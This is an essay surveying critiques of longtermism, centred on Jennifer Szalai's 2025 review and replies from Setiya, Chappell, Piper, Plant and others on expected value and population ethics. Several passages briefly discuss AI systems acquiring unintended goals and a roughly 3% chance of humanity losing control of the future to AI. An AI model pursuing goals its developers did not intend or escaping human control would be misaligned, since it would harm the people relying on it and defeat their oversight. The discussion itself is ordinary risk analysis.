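# Responses to Jennifer Szalai's Critique of Longtermism

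## Szalai's article and the direct replies to it

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. Jennifer Szalai, the nonfiction book critic of *The New York Times* since 2018, criticised it in April 2025 while reviewing a book about Silicon Valley. She also criticised both effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism developed, and the technology billionaires who have funded it.

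Szalai may also have written an essay on effective altruism from December 2022, but its title, date and argument are unconfirmed. If the date is right, the essay came out a month after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed, so she cannot have been predicting the failure. Only the 2025 review gives a firm basis for judging her views.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and MacAskill's book

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its name dates from 2011, when two young British organisations set up a joint parent body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. Giving What We Can, one of the two, asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income. The other, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford, co-founded all three.

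Much of the early work concerned global poverty. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge-fund employees started in 2007, compares charities by what a donation achieves. Its leading recommendations have included the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Some effective altruists also practise earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. As Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run* explains, this tends to mean working in finance or technology instead of taking a badly paid nonprofit job.

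Many of these choices are based on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives, so by this measure it is better than the certainty of saving fifty.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which Basic Books published in the United States in August 2022, brought longtermism to a general audience. In "Save the Children's Children", in the *Literary Review*, Baggini quotes MacAskill's three-sentence summary of the case for it: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. The first sentence is a moral premise. MacAskill argues that if a person's welfare matters equally wherever that person lives, it also matters equally whenever that person lives. The second holds because a humanity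 that survives for a very long time could include far more people than are alive now. The third holds if people today can prevent a catastrophe that would end civilisation, or change the values and institutions that civilisation carries forward. Baggini remarks that the sentences look boringly obvious but their implications are not.

Disagreement inside the movement is mostly about the third premise. In *What We Owe The Future*, an essay named after MacAskill's book, Piper reports that people who work on cash transfers or clean water doubt that anyone can predictably improve future people's lives, though they almost never deny that those people matter. Piper shares the longtermist outlook but finds the book weak on this point. MacAskill often shows that someone influenced later centuries, and he does not estimate how many others tried and failed.

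MacAskill also separates longtermism from strong longtermism, on which the long-term future is *the* key moral priority of our time and not merely one of them. His book makes the case for the weaker view. The difference will matter for Szalai's best-known example. (Whether it is good in itself to bring happy people into existence is a separate dispute, and the philosopher Kieran Setiya took it up in the *Boston Review*.)

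The *Times* reviewed *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. Piper mentions that review without naming the reviewer, and nothing connects Szalai with it.

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, as Axios' *The hit to effective altruism* (2022) reported that month. MacAskill had advised the FTX Future Fund, a charity that funded longtermist projects.

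### What Szalai argued in 2025

Szalai came to the subject through *More Everything Forever*, a book by Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics. In *Go to Mars, never die and other big pipe dreams*, Szalai (2025) calls it "smart and wonderfully readable", and Hachette, the publisher, now uses those words to promote it on its page for the book. The *Times* put the review online on 23 April 2025 under a slightly different headline, *Go to Mars, Never Die and Other Big Tech Pipe Dreams* (2025). Much of the review reports Becker's views approvingly, so some of the claims are his and some are hers.

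She begins with Elon Musk's prediction that a million people will live on Mars in twenty years, a move he presents as a matter of survival. Becker answers that Mars has heavy surface radiation, toxic dust, and an atmosphere that would boil the saliva off a person's tongue. Only a few settlers could live there, in pressurised tunnels, and they would need regular shipments of food and water from Earth. Szalai leaves the reader to conclude that such a colony could not safeguard humanity against the loss of Earth, which undermines Musk's argument.

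She then turns to what Becker calls "the ideology of technological salvation". He finds it reductive, because it turns the world's problems into technical ones, and profitable, because it suits an industry that has to keep growing. He most emphasizes its promise of transcendence, an imagined end so good that it excuses breaking any limit, including ordinary morality. According to the London Review of Books' *Going Infinite*, critics of earning to give had made a related complaint, that it permitted antisocial choices as long as the person making them intended a long-term payoff for humanity. MacAskill rejects that inference in *What We Owe the Future*, where he writes that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. His warning shows that a longtermist need not reason the way Becker describes, but not that rich donors avoid doing so.

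Szalai turns next to artificial intelligence. She credits Becker with showing that the technology's champions and its doomsayers share a belief that it will bring either paradise or annihilation. Her example of a champion is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. For the doomsayers, she cites a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips ends up turning everything into them. However, she explains "A.I. alignment" loosely, as covering both the risk that machines will take people's jobs and the risk that they will kill everyone. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and a perfectly aligned system could still put people out of work.

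Szalai states her own view most clearly when she discusses what billionaires neglect. She asks, in effect, why someone who got rich from contrarian bets would spend time on stubborn, ordinary problems such as poverty and inequality when they could try to colonise the galaxy. She then turns to effective altruism, which has received a lot of money from Silicon Valley and, in her account, has given "scholarly legitimacy" to the billionaires' hobbyhorses in return.

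In the last part of the review, Szalai sees "the primal fear of death" beneath all these projects, and quotes two writers whom Becker also quotes. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI, describes space as an imperial ambition and an escape from the limits of bodies and regulation. Meghan O'Gieblyn writes that eternal questions have turned into engineering problems. This diagnosis may well be right about some of these people, but it has little bearing on whether their forecasts are true, because a frightened person can be correct about a danger. Szalai closes by endorsing Becker's plea for compassion and for more attention to our planet and the people on it.

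Szalai does not mention MacAskill, Bankman-Fried or FTX, although FTX had failed more than two years earlier. Her criticism of longtermism in this review therefore rests mainly on one calculation.

### The trillion lives

Szalai objects that influential effective altruists have reached "truly bizarre" results by multiplying tiny probabilities of averting a catastrophe by gigantic numbers of future humans. Her example is a prominent paper she does not name. She says it concluded that spending $100 on AI safety saves one trillion future lives, which is far more good than spending the money on mosquito nets would do in the near term. She also cites Becker's comment that, for a strong longtermist, an AI safety company in Silicon Valley is a more worthwhile humanitarian cause than saving lives in the tropics.

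The trillion is an expected value, not a forecast, and it is the product of two numbers:

expected lives saved = (number of future lives at stake) × (reduction in the chance of losing them)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10²⁴ people could live in the future and that spending $100 lowers the probability of losing that future by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). That $100 would save a trillion (10¹²) lives in expectation. If mosquito nets save one life for every $5,000, $100 spent on nets would save a fiftieth of a life in expectation.

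A sceptic might object that the one-in-a-trillion figure is a wild guess and ten billion times too high. But multiplying the corrected probability, 10⁻²², by 10²⁴ future lives still gives a hundred lives, compared with a fiftieth of a life for malaria. Nobody could measure a probability that small, yet almost any error in it would leave the ranking unchanged because the number of future lives is so large. Malaria spending can hardly rank first under this method, which is a good reason to examine the method more closely.

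Szalai does not say which step she would reject. She might think the probabilities are invented, or that possible people don't count the way existing people do, or she might doubt that expected value is a sound guide when the probabilities are tiny. Her phrase about minuscule probabilities fits the last objection best. Philosophers illustrate this objection with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets money from someone who maximises expected value by promising an absurdly large reward. However unlikely the promise is to be kept, the stranger can always raise the reward until paying has the higher expected value.

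Longtermists answer this objection in two ways. Some accept that it is correct to prefer a minute chance of a vast good, even though this is counterintuitive. Others deny that longtermism depends on minute chances, because they think the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) is in the range that people already guard against, as when they wear a seat belt. The second answer is more persuasive, but it changes which probability is being discussed. The chance that a catastrophe happens may be substantial even if the chance that one $100 donation prevents it is tiny. A single vote or one household's contribution to a flood barrier is also very unlikely to decide the outcome, and few people think either is foolish for that reason. The AI case differs because people know so little about whether the work that donations fund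 reduces the risk.

Piper, writing from inside the movement, concedes part of Szalai's complaint. MacAskill's book does not argue for chasing one-in-a-billion chances of helping trillions of people, and Piper says he doesn't believe in doing so. But to Piper, the argument feels like an obvious consequence of a book that dwells on the size of the future and then surveys rather lightly what might influence it. On this reading, Szalai's criticism applies to the mood of popular longtermism, even where it does not apply to what MacAskill claims.

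Piper's account of how longtermists spend their time is a stronger objection to Szalai. Most of those who work on AI and biosecurity may care about trillions of unborn people, but they are trying to stop a specific new technology from killing everyone within the next hundred years. MacAskill puts the chance of losing control of the future to AI systems at around 3% this century, and Piper writes that most longtermists are substantially more pessimistic. If such a loss of control killed everyone, a 3% chance would mean about 240 million expected deaths, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive.

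The dispute then depends on whether the danger is real. Szalai quotes Becker's flat statement that the threat doesn't exist, and she calls the thought experiments on existential risk far-fetched. She argues for neither judgment in the review, and uses the paper clip example to represent the whole worry. Piper, who states the worry without that example, says that current training methods give AI systems goals that their developers did not directly program and cannot evaluate, and that this gets more dangerous as the systems grow more powerful. A reader would need a reply to this argument to side with Szalai, and her review doesn't contain one.

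Szalai's case that longtermism neglects the poor is mixed. The mosquito nets that she and Becker contrast with longtermism are among the causes effective altruists favour most, and donors gave an estimated $416 million in 2019 to charities that the movement had identified as effective. Szalai does say that effective altruists encourage the use of reason and data in giving, but she leaves out where much of the resulting money has gone. Becker's sentence about the tropics, however, fairly describes what strong longtermism implies if one accepts the paper's numbers. It does not follow from the weaker view in MacAskill's book, which allows for other priorities of equal importance.

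### Replies

No known reply names Szalai's review. This is weak evidence that nobody wrote one, because a short reply in a newsletter or comment thread is easy to miss.

Effective altruists did respond to the book she praised, Becker's *More Everything Forever*. A post of the same name on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, summarises and comments on the book's chapters. The writer expected a familiar left-wing critique of effective altruism and neighbouring communities, and reports finding one. The post pays particular attention to the fourth chapter, "The Ethicist at the End of the Universe", where Becker deals most directly with effective altruism. Because the post responds to Becker, it applies to Szalai only where she repeats him, and even there, calling the critique familiar doesn't show whether it is sound.

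Two other exchanges on the forum concern the *Times* and could be mistaken for replies to Szalai. In *Headline*, Chappell, a philosopher who specialises in ethical theory, responded to hostile reader comments on an article about how effective altruism had led Bankman-Fried to a Wall Street firm. Chappell thought many of the commenters had misunderstood the ideas, understandably, because the article had barely explained them, and directed them to a set of questions and answers.

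The other is *NYT*, a thread from December 2024 about an article that asked whether charity should be optimised at all. One participant complained that the newspaper had missed the basic problem that the world doesn't have enough resources to fix everything, so somebody has to make uncomfortable choices about whom to help first. The thread predates Szalai's review by four months, but it would still be reasonable to put the point about triage to her, because she asks for more attention to present suffering without saying how to divide it. She could accept the need for triage and still object to ranking causes in a way that lets trillions of hypothetical people outweigh a child with malaria every time.

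## The Boston Review's objection to counting future lives, and the answers

Szalai never said which step of the trillion-lives calculation she would reject. Kieran Setiya had already rejected a specific step more than two years earlier in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's book that the *Boston Review* published on 15 August 2022. Setiya (2022) argued that extra happy lives do not, by themselves, make the world better.

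### What Setiya grants MacAskill

Setiya accepts most of what MacAskill says about scale. If humanity lasts another million years, which is typical for a mammal species, and its population is a tenth of today's, another 8 trillion people will live, or a thousand for each person alive today. He also accepts that present choices affect whether those people exist, what values they hold and what sort of planet they get.

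Setiya also doesn't dismiss longtermism as utilitarianism, the theory that people must maximise total expected well-being. A utilitarian would have to kill a million people if that cut the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percent and had no other bad effects. Effective altruists can refuse, because their altruism, as he describes it, respects other people's rights. But the same calculation applies when they ask how to do the most good with what they give. Someone who could either save a million people today or cut the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percent would do more expected good by cutting the risk and letting the million die.

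Setiya disagrees with MacAskill's conclusion that we should try to ensure that "future civilization will be big." Someone can want future people to live well without wanting there to be more of them. To get from the first to the second, MacAskill needs claims from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Setiya finds those claims contentious and counterintuitive. Even if the calculations are correct, their results depend on an earlier decision about what to count.

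He illustrates this with three outcomes: world peace, the death of 99 percent of humanity, and extinction. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst, and many would say the biggest difference is between the first and second. Longtermists say it is between the second and third, because survivors might rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent trillions of births.

### Where a critic can break the calculation

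Suppose, for illustration, that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future and that some project cuts the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percent, or one in a million (10⁻⁶):

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰

The project saves ten billion lives in expectation, so it beats one that would certainly save a billion people today. With Setiya's lower figure of 8 trillion future lives, it saves 8 million in expectation.

A critic could attack the population estimate, since such estimates vary widely. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Book Review*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports MacAskill's figure of about 50 quadrillion (5 × 10¹⁶) people if humanity keeps its present size for 500 million years. Alexander adds that a billion years spread across our supercluster of galaxies could bring the number to 10³². But a small cut to the estimate achieves little, because the 10¹⁶ figure would have to fall ten-thousandfold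 before the project did no better than rescuing a million people.

The probability is easier to dispute, because nobody has measured it. If the project lowers the risk by one in a trillion, it saves ten thousand lives in expectation, but if it backfires, lives are lost. Alexander supposes MacAskill would put the chance of affecting the future closer to 1 percent. That would answer the worry about acting on tiny probabilities, but 1 percent is also a guess.

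Some critics would accept the probability but refuse to give very small chances their full weight. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, an essay on the EA Forum, Chappell points out that this has implausible consequences, and that the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas have proved that every alternative does too. Imagine a person with one year to live who can swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9 percent chance of ten years and otherwise kills at once. A second ticket multiplies the prize by ten again and the chance of survival by 0.999 again, and so on. Each extra ticket looks worth taking, but someone who keeps taking them ends up almost sure to die, with a tiny chance of an extremely long life. The person can be reckless and go on, be timid and at some point turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that a chain of improvements adds up to an improvement.

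Setiya denies that adding future lives makes the world better. If he is right, the number of those lives doesn't matter, and the calculation should count only the people whom the catastrophe would kill. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation, so rescuing a million people is 125 times better. He concludes that "our ethical equations are not swamped by small risks of extinction." He still thinks society may be doing much less than it should about pandemics and nuclear war.

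### Two possible children

The view behind this is the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a happy person to the world does not in itself make the world better or worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised it in 1973 with the slogan that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. People who hold this view usually still think it is bad to create a miserable person.

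Alexander retells one of MacAskill's arguments against this objection. Having a child who would suffer constantly is bad. If the child's condition were made gradually milder, at some point having the child would be exactly neutral. Having a healthy child is better than having a child with that mild condition, so it must be good.

A tidier version, which comes from the philosopher John Broome, compares three outcomes. A couple has no child, or a child with welfare 70, or a child with welfare 90, where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. If neutrality means that a happy birth is exactly as good as no birth, then:

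- no child = a child at 70
- no child = a child at 90
- therefore a child at 70 = a child at 90

But the child at 90 is plainly the better outcome, so neutrality in this form contradicts itself.

Setiya replies that, under neutrality, the two choices are *on a par* rather than exactly equally good, as long as the child's life would go well enough. He suggests that being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, and neither is strictly better. It doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever it pays. Similarly, both children can be on a par with no child even though the child at 90 is better than the child at 70.

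One commenter under Chappell's essay complained that this violates transitivity, the rule that if a relation holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. Another reply defended Setiya, arguing that parity, as the philosopher Ruth Chang developed the idea, is not meant to be transitive. That seems right, because "better than" can be transitive even if "on a par with" isn't, and the contradiction arises only if the options are exactly equal. The version with the gradually milder illness likewise fails because it assumes a single neutral point, whereas Setiya sees a wide band.

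Setiya also holds that parents should welcome a child's existence once the child is born, though they needn't have seen the birth as an improvement beforehand. City Journal's reviewer asks how adding something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement. The reviewer assumes that a happy life is a good the world can have more or less of, whereas Setiya holds that it is good for the person who has it. His exception for miserable lives is harder to defend. If the suffering of someone who doesn't yet exist counts against creating them, their happiness ought to count in favour. Defenders of neutrality such as Johann Frick answer that reasons to benefit people depend on those people existing. Promises are similar, in that it is wrong to make one you will break, but nobody has a duty to make more promises just to keep them.

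### What parity costs

The trouble starts when adding a life also makes someone else better or worse off. *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022), a handout for a talk, quotes Setiya's conclusion and tests it with an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The numbers are welfare levels, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Possible third person |
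|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | – |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | – |

Moving from D to F lowers the second person's welfare by one point and adds a third person. Since adding people is neutral, F should be worse than D. But E only adds a person to D, so E is on a par with D. F is better than E because its welfare is more equal and totals 9 instead of 8. If F were worse than D, then E, which is worse than F, would also be worse than D, and it isn't. So F is not worse than D, and the extra life has cancelled a real loss. An extra life can cancel a gain in the same way. Moving from G to E raises the second person's welfare, but E does not count as better than G.

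Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". He noticed that if climate change greatly alters the size of the future population, greedy neutrality implies that global warming is "probably not bad, but neutral", a conclusion few people who worry about the climate would want to defend.

Steele then turns to Setiya's own example and finds that peace and extinction may be incomparable. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction leaves the present generation with a well-being of 1 and nobody after it, while peace gives the present generation and a later one 9 each. In a third outcome, the present generation stays at 1 and the later one gets 20. This outcome differs from extinction only by adding people, so neutrality implies that the two are on a par. But it is better than peace, because its total is 21 rather than 18. If peace were better than extinction, the third outcome would be too, which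 neutrality rules out. So peace isn't better than extinction, although Setiya began by agreeing that it is.

Setiya could avoid this problem by denying that totals settle the matter even when the population is the same size. He does say we should care about those who are worse off, and the present generation does terribly in the imagined case. But he would then need a second principle, beyond neutrality, to limit how far later people's gains can outweigh present people's losses. Steele thinks some version of neutrality may be defensible, but that critics would do better to ask whether ordinary choices have the structure longtermists describe.

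### The repugnant conclusion

Setiya accepts neutrality despite its problems because the obvious alternative, the total view, looks worse to him. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it, so a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and Setiya rejects the total view for implying it.

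Alexander shows how innocent the route to it can look. World A has 5 billion people at happiness 100, the maximum. World B has those same people plus another 5 billion at 80, perhaps on another planet, who cost the first group nothing. World C has 10 billion people at 95, which is more equal than B and better on average. Repeat the moves and there are 20 billion people at 90, then 40 billion at 85, and in the end an immense population barely above zero. (Alexander stops at a trillion people with happiness 0.01, which is too few. Their total is 10 billion, against 500 billion in World A, so he needs more than 50 trillion of them.)

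MacAskill accepts the repugnant conclusion. He and 28 other philosophers signed a statement saying that implying this conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, rejects the conclusion: "Just don't create new people!" If pressed for a principle, he says it is always bad to create people with lives below zero, and neutral to slightly bad to create people whose lives are positive but below average. This principle stops the argument at World B. It also implies that very poor people do something slightly wrong by having children, which he dismisses as a minor sin outweighed by the parents' joy.

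The "slightly bad" in Alexander's rule causes a further problem. He reports MacAskill's proof that anyone who sets a quality threshold above zero must sometimes prefer creating a few tortured people to creating many mildly happy ones. The same proof seems to apply to his own rule, since enough slightly bad births will add up to something worse than one terrible life. He half expects this, and says that if every set of principles leads to something awful when extended to infinity, he will refuse to extend his. This is hopeless as a theory, though most people would probably do the same.

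Alexander therefore reaches a position close to Setiya's, but he does not respond to Setiya's argument and mentions the *Boston Review* only in a list of outlets that had featured the book. He thinks the dispute rarely changes what anyone should do, because a pandemic or nuclear war in the next few decades could kill people who are already alive.

### Chappell's reply to Setiya

The most direct answer from inside effective altruism is Chappell's *Puzzles for Everyone*, which replies to Setiya by name. Chappell (2022), in *Review of What We Owe the Future*, found the case for longtermism compelling, but that review came out on the same day as Setiya's and doesn't reply to it.

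Chappell accuses Setiya of offering a false choice between total utilitarianism and neutrality, and of mentioning none of neutrality's drawbacks. If happy lives add no value, as neutrality holds, a future utopia is no better than a barren rock. A good enough party for everyone now alive could make up for an extinction that prevented all later generations. By the same reasoning, a party in Cleopatra's time could have made up for preventing every generation since, including ours. Chappell finds these results far more repugnant than the repugnant conclusion. He adds that neutrality doesn't even avoid the original problem, because it puts utopia on a par with Parfit's enormous drab world instead of ranking utopia higher.

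Chappell also applies the puzzle to a single life. Adding up moments would make a life of countless, barely pleasant moments better than a century in utopia, which seems just as wrong. Being neutral about extra time can't solve this, because early death would then be harmless. Some other theory must handle the case, and Chappell asks why it shouldn't handle populations too. Setiya can answer that dying young is a loss to the person who dies, while never being conceived isn't a loss to anyone. They disagree about whether that difference matters, so the analogy will mostly persuade people who already doubted neutrality.

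The barren rock case is harder to answer. Commenters on the essay pointed out that neutrality concerns only creating people for its own sake, and that existing people usually want humanity to go on. Scientific work and tree planting would lose much of their meaning if humanity didn't. But this reply makes the value of the future depend on the present generation's wishes, so a generation that stopped caring could let humanity end without making anything worse.

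Setiya has a better reply. Long Now Boston, a group that urges people to be better ancestors, advertised one of his talks with the idea that size doesn't matter in itself but "the continuation of the human story" does, because humanity has unfinished business with injustice and ignorance, and creativity it has not yet used. On this view, utopia is clearly better than a rock. The view also resembles perfectionism, which holds that excellence has value of its own and is one of the two kinds of theory Chappell thinks might avoid both bad results. Setiya may be closer to Chappell than the tone of his essay suggests. The view doesn't bring back MacAskill's arithmetic, since a story with a thousand times as many characters isn't a thousand times better. But it does make extinction much worse than eight billion deaths, though no one knows how much worse.

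*Puzzles for Some*, a post written in reply, rejects the demand for a complete ranking. It accepts judgments about particular worlds described in detail, but sees no reason to believe in a single welfare ranking of every possible population. Chappell replied that this amounts to giving up on moral theory, and so offers no better theory.

### Piper and Plant on the book itself

Piper mentions the *Boston Review* only in passing and doesn't discuss neutrality, but complains that MacAskill's views are "eccentric" within his own movement. Most longtermists who work on AI worry about systems with goals that nobody intended. MacAskill thinks it more likely that developers will succeed in giving AI the goals they want, and that those goals will reflect the narrow values of the twenty-first century, so he puts great weight on improving those values first. Most of his colleagues would rather make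 sure that humanity survives.

This bears on Setiya's objection, though Piper doesn't spell out how. Better values would help whoever lives later, and Setiya agrees that we should improve the lives of people who will exist. But the case for preventing extinction for the sake of trillions of unborn people depends on counting their births as a good. His argument therefore weakens the case for MacAskill's unusual priority, improving values, less than the case for preventing extinction, the priority most longtermists share. They can still appeal to the people an extinction would kill.

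Michael Plant, a philosopher at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre and the Happier Lives Institute, comes closest to Setiya, though without mentioning him. In his *Utilitas* review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) says he wanted to share MacAskill's enthusiasm but found the case unpersuasive. He argues that the three premises don't entail the conclusion, because philosophers also matter, could be numerous and could have better lives, yet nobody infers that helping them is a key moral priority.

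Plant's main charge is that "future people count" hides the difficulty. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical, and it is much less clear that hypothetical people count. Plant says MacAskill knows this but leaves it until chapter 8, spends about four pages defending the total view, and still tells general readers that his premises aren't particularly controversial. That criticism is fair, because a premise that many specialists reject after serious reflection is controversial even if it is true.

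Plant also argues that we can't make future people's lives go better. Almost any policy changes who meets whom and so who is born. If a policy means that Bob will exist instead of Angela, it hasn't improved life for either of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it creates a difficulty for Setiya too, because it means we could make almost nobody in the far future better off. But he already accepts that a child at 90 is a better outcome than a child at 70, and he can answer that this judgment doesn't require them to be the same child.

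Szalai's 2025 review doesn't discuss population ethics. Her complaint was about minuscule probabilities, while Setiya's objection would stand even if the probabilities were large and well measured. His objection would still help her case. In the earlier illustration, $100 of AI safety spending lowered the risk by one in a trillion. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, that saves 0.008 lives in expectation, compared with 0.02 for mosquito nets. But a risk reduction three times larger would reverse the result, so she would still have to show that the danger from AI is as far-fetched as she says, and Setiya's argument doesn't help her do that.

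## The New Yorker and other doubters on money and influence

On 15 August 2022, the day Setiya's review appeared, *The New Yorker* published an issue with a long profile of MacAskill, Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (2022; titled *Do Better* in print). The piece was about MacAskill and his movement, and was not a review of *What We Owe the Future*. Lewis-Kraus asked whether people who had set out to help the global poor, and now worried about runaway AI, had seen the threats clearly or lost their way.

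### A rich movement and its reluctant leader

Lewis-Kraus found it convenient that a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists had decided that people in their own fields were the most likely to save humanity. One reader on the EA Forum replied that people dismiss outsiders who warn about a field as cranks, and if they also dismiss insiders as self-important, nobody is left to give a warning. That defends the warning, but Lewis-Kraus's suspicion also applies to the remedy, which was to fund more people like those giving the warning.

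*The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, The New Republic's hostile review of MacAskill's book, quotes his admission that longtermism at first "left me cold" because real people were facing real problems.

By September 2022 the movement had $46.1 billion in committed funding, according to Salon's *Selling “longtermism”*. Lewis-Kraus reported that it was spending more and more of its money on itself. Expected-value reasoning can justify much of this spending. A hypothetical $50,000 student retreat with a one-in-10,000 chance of producing someone who later gives away $1 billion has an expected return of $100,000 in donations, twice its cost. Similar reasoning made it easy to defend laundry services for undergraduate groups and, as one person admitted with a wince, "retreats to teach people how to run retreats". Josh Morrison, who founded a pandemic-response organisation, complained on the forum about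 the "Ponzi-ishness" of it all. Even if each recruit mainly finds more recruits, someone eventually has to help people outside the movement.

Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Lewis-Kraus that donors such as Bankman-Fried had too much say over the movement's priorities. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp had written a paper criticising research on existential risk, and some senior scholars tried to stop them publishing it, fearing a loss of funding. She wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies and rely less on technology billionaires. When she took her concerns to MacAskill, she felt he listened perfunctorily and did nothing.

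Other members said the leaders would say anything in public to maximise their impact. Lewis-Kraus thought some of this was paranoia, but he found a core group that controlled public messaging. Its members debated how to say that climate change probably mattered less than runaway AI without sounding like "denialists or jerks". He wondered whether MacAskill had taken him swimming in a frigid lake to seem less calculating.

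Effective altruists mostly liked the profile, and several forum readers praised it as thorough and fair. The most detailed forum response objected to its gossip and said Lewis-Kraus had not raised the same suspicion of image management when he profiled a businessman. But it credited him with considering whether MacAskill was acting in bad faith and deciding that he wasn't. Lewis-Kraus conceded that members saw themselves as simply trying to allocate limited resources, which most charities and governments do with too little thought.

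### Softening the argument to sell it

Émile Torres, a former longtermist, mainly criticized longtermists' messaging. Torres's best evidence in Salon is a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill discussed how to define "longtermism". One option was a strong definition, on which nothing should concern us more than how the distant future turns out. MacAskill thought this view was "probably right" but chose a weaker definition, partly because he expected most people, including policymakers, to find it attractive. He wrote that longtermists would achieve most of what they wanted if the public acted on the weaker view.

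Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali posed this as a dilemma for MacAskill in a Democracy Journal review published after FTX failed. (They rely on Torres's collection of forum posts, so their review isn't independent corroboration.) Reich had served on GiveWell's board for six years, and he and Manuali praise the movement's early work on poverty. They argue that if MacAskill believes strong longtermism, he should defend it openly. In a 2019 paper, he and the philosopher Hilary Greaves wrote that decision-makers can often ignore effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties. If he holds only the weaker view, they say, he needs no new theory, because concern for people alive now and in the near future already justifies guarding against pandemics and dangerous AI.

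MacAskill has a partial defence. He discussed the wording in public, separated the two views in an appendix to his book, and, with Greaves, cut the passage about ignoring a thousand years because they feared it would mislead readers. People often campaign for a modest measure while hoping for a bigger one, and that is honest as long as they don't deny the bigger aim. But an appendix is a poor place for a view he thinks is probably right.

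The weaker view also implies more than Reich and Manuali acknowledge. They mention the book's advice to leave some fossil fuels in the ground so that survivors of a collapse could restart industry. Concern for people alive now gives little reason to do that.

Torres's second example is digital people, conscious beings who live in computer simulations. In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill estimated that about 10⁴⁵ of them could live in the Milky Way. The book mentions digital minds only as workers who could speed up research. MacAskill told Reddit users that he had wanted to discuss them further but ran out of space. Torres suspects he thought they would sound too strange.

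The omission matters because the most startling results in the literature need populations on this scale. The New Republic's reviewer cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who developed the idea of existential risk. It allows a 1 percent chance that a huge future population is possible, and finds that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. The reviewer puts that population at "quadrillions", which is far too few:

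10¹⁵ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻⁷

That is one ten-millionth of a life. To reach Bostrom's 10²⁰ lives, the future would have to hold about 10⁴² people, or ten billion times Alexander's highest estimate. A reader who never hears about digital people can't see where such conclusions come from. But MacAskill's own argument doesn't need digital people, since 50 quadrillion future people are enough.

Torres is less convincing about Toby Ord, a longtermist philosopher who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Torres suggests that Ord picked a figure high enough to attract money and low enough to leave hope, and contrasts it with the futurist Bruce Tonn's estimate for extinction, which is at most one in tens of millions. Torres has no evidence of Ord's motive. The two estimates also measure different things, because an existential catastrophe needn't kill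 everyone. Even so, a gap of more than a millionfold is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

### Whom the far future suits

Christine Emba, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, argued that longtermism suits the people who fund it. In the passages that City Journal's reviewer quotes, she calls it "tailor-made" for elites in technology, finance and philosophy. Because unborn people can't complain or interfere, she argues, rich people can pursue AI or bioengineering on their behalf without dealing with living people in need or questioning the system that made them rich.

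The reviewer replies that attacking questionable systems is hardly difficult or dangerous in the age of social media. This misses her point, because a billionaire who criticises the source of his own wealth has more to lose than a stranger posting online. A better reply is that people who can't complain need someone to speak for them, which is MacAskill's whole case. But this doesn't address Emba's worry about accountability, since future people can't dismiss an advocate who gets their interests wrong.

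In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach describe how a billionaire might use donations to avoid regulation of a technology that does harm now and could do much worse later. Funding thinkers who concentrate on the distant danger can persuade the public that someone is dealing with the big problem and that present harms are worth enduring. Kaspersen and Wallach think MacAskill means well, but call longtermism a possible "Trojan horse" for other people's interests. They say that institutes studying the risks of advanced AI get much of their money from billionaires who are building it, but they don't show that any donor gave to avoid regulation. They also quote MacAskill suggesting that the United Nations might help regulate or slow down some areas of AI, and an investor in AI would have no obvious reason to fund someone who suggests this.

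Donors, whether sincere or vain, may have had a simpler reason for liking the movement. David Callahan, editor of the website Inside Philanthropy, says in MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) that it gave them an "off-the-shelf methodology" for looking sophisticated and data-driven.

### Growth on a limited planet

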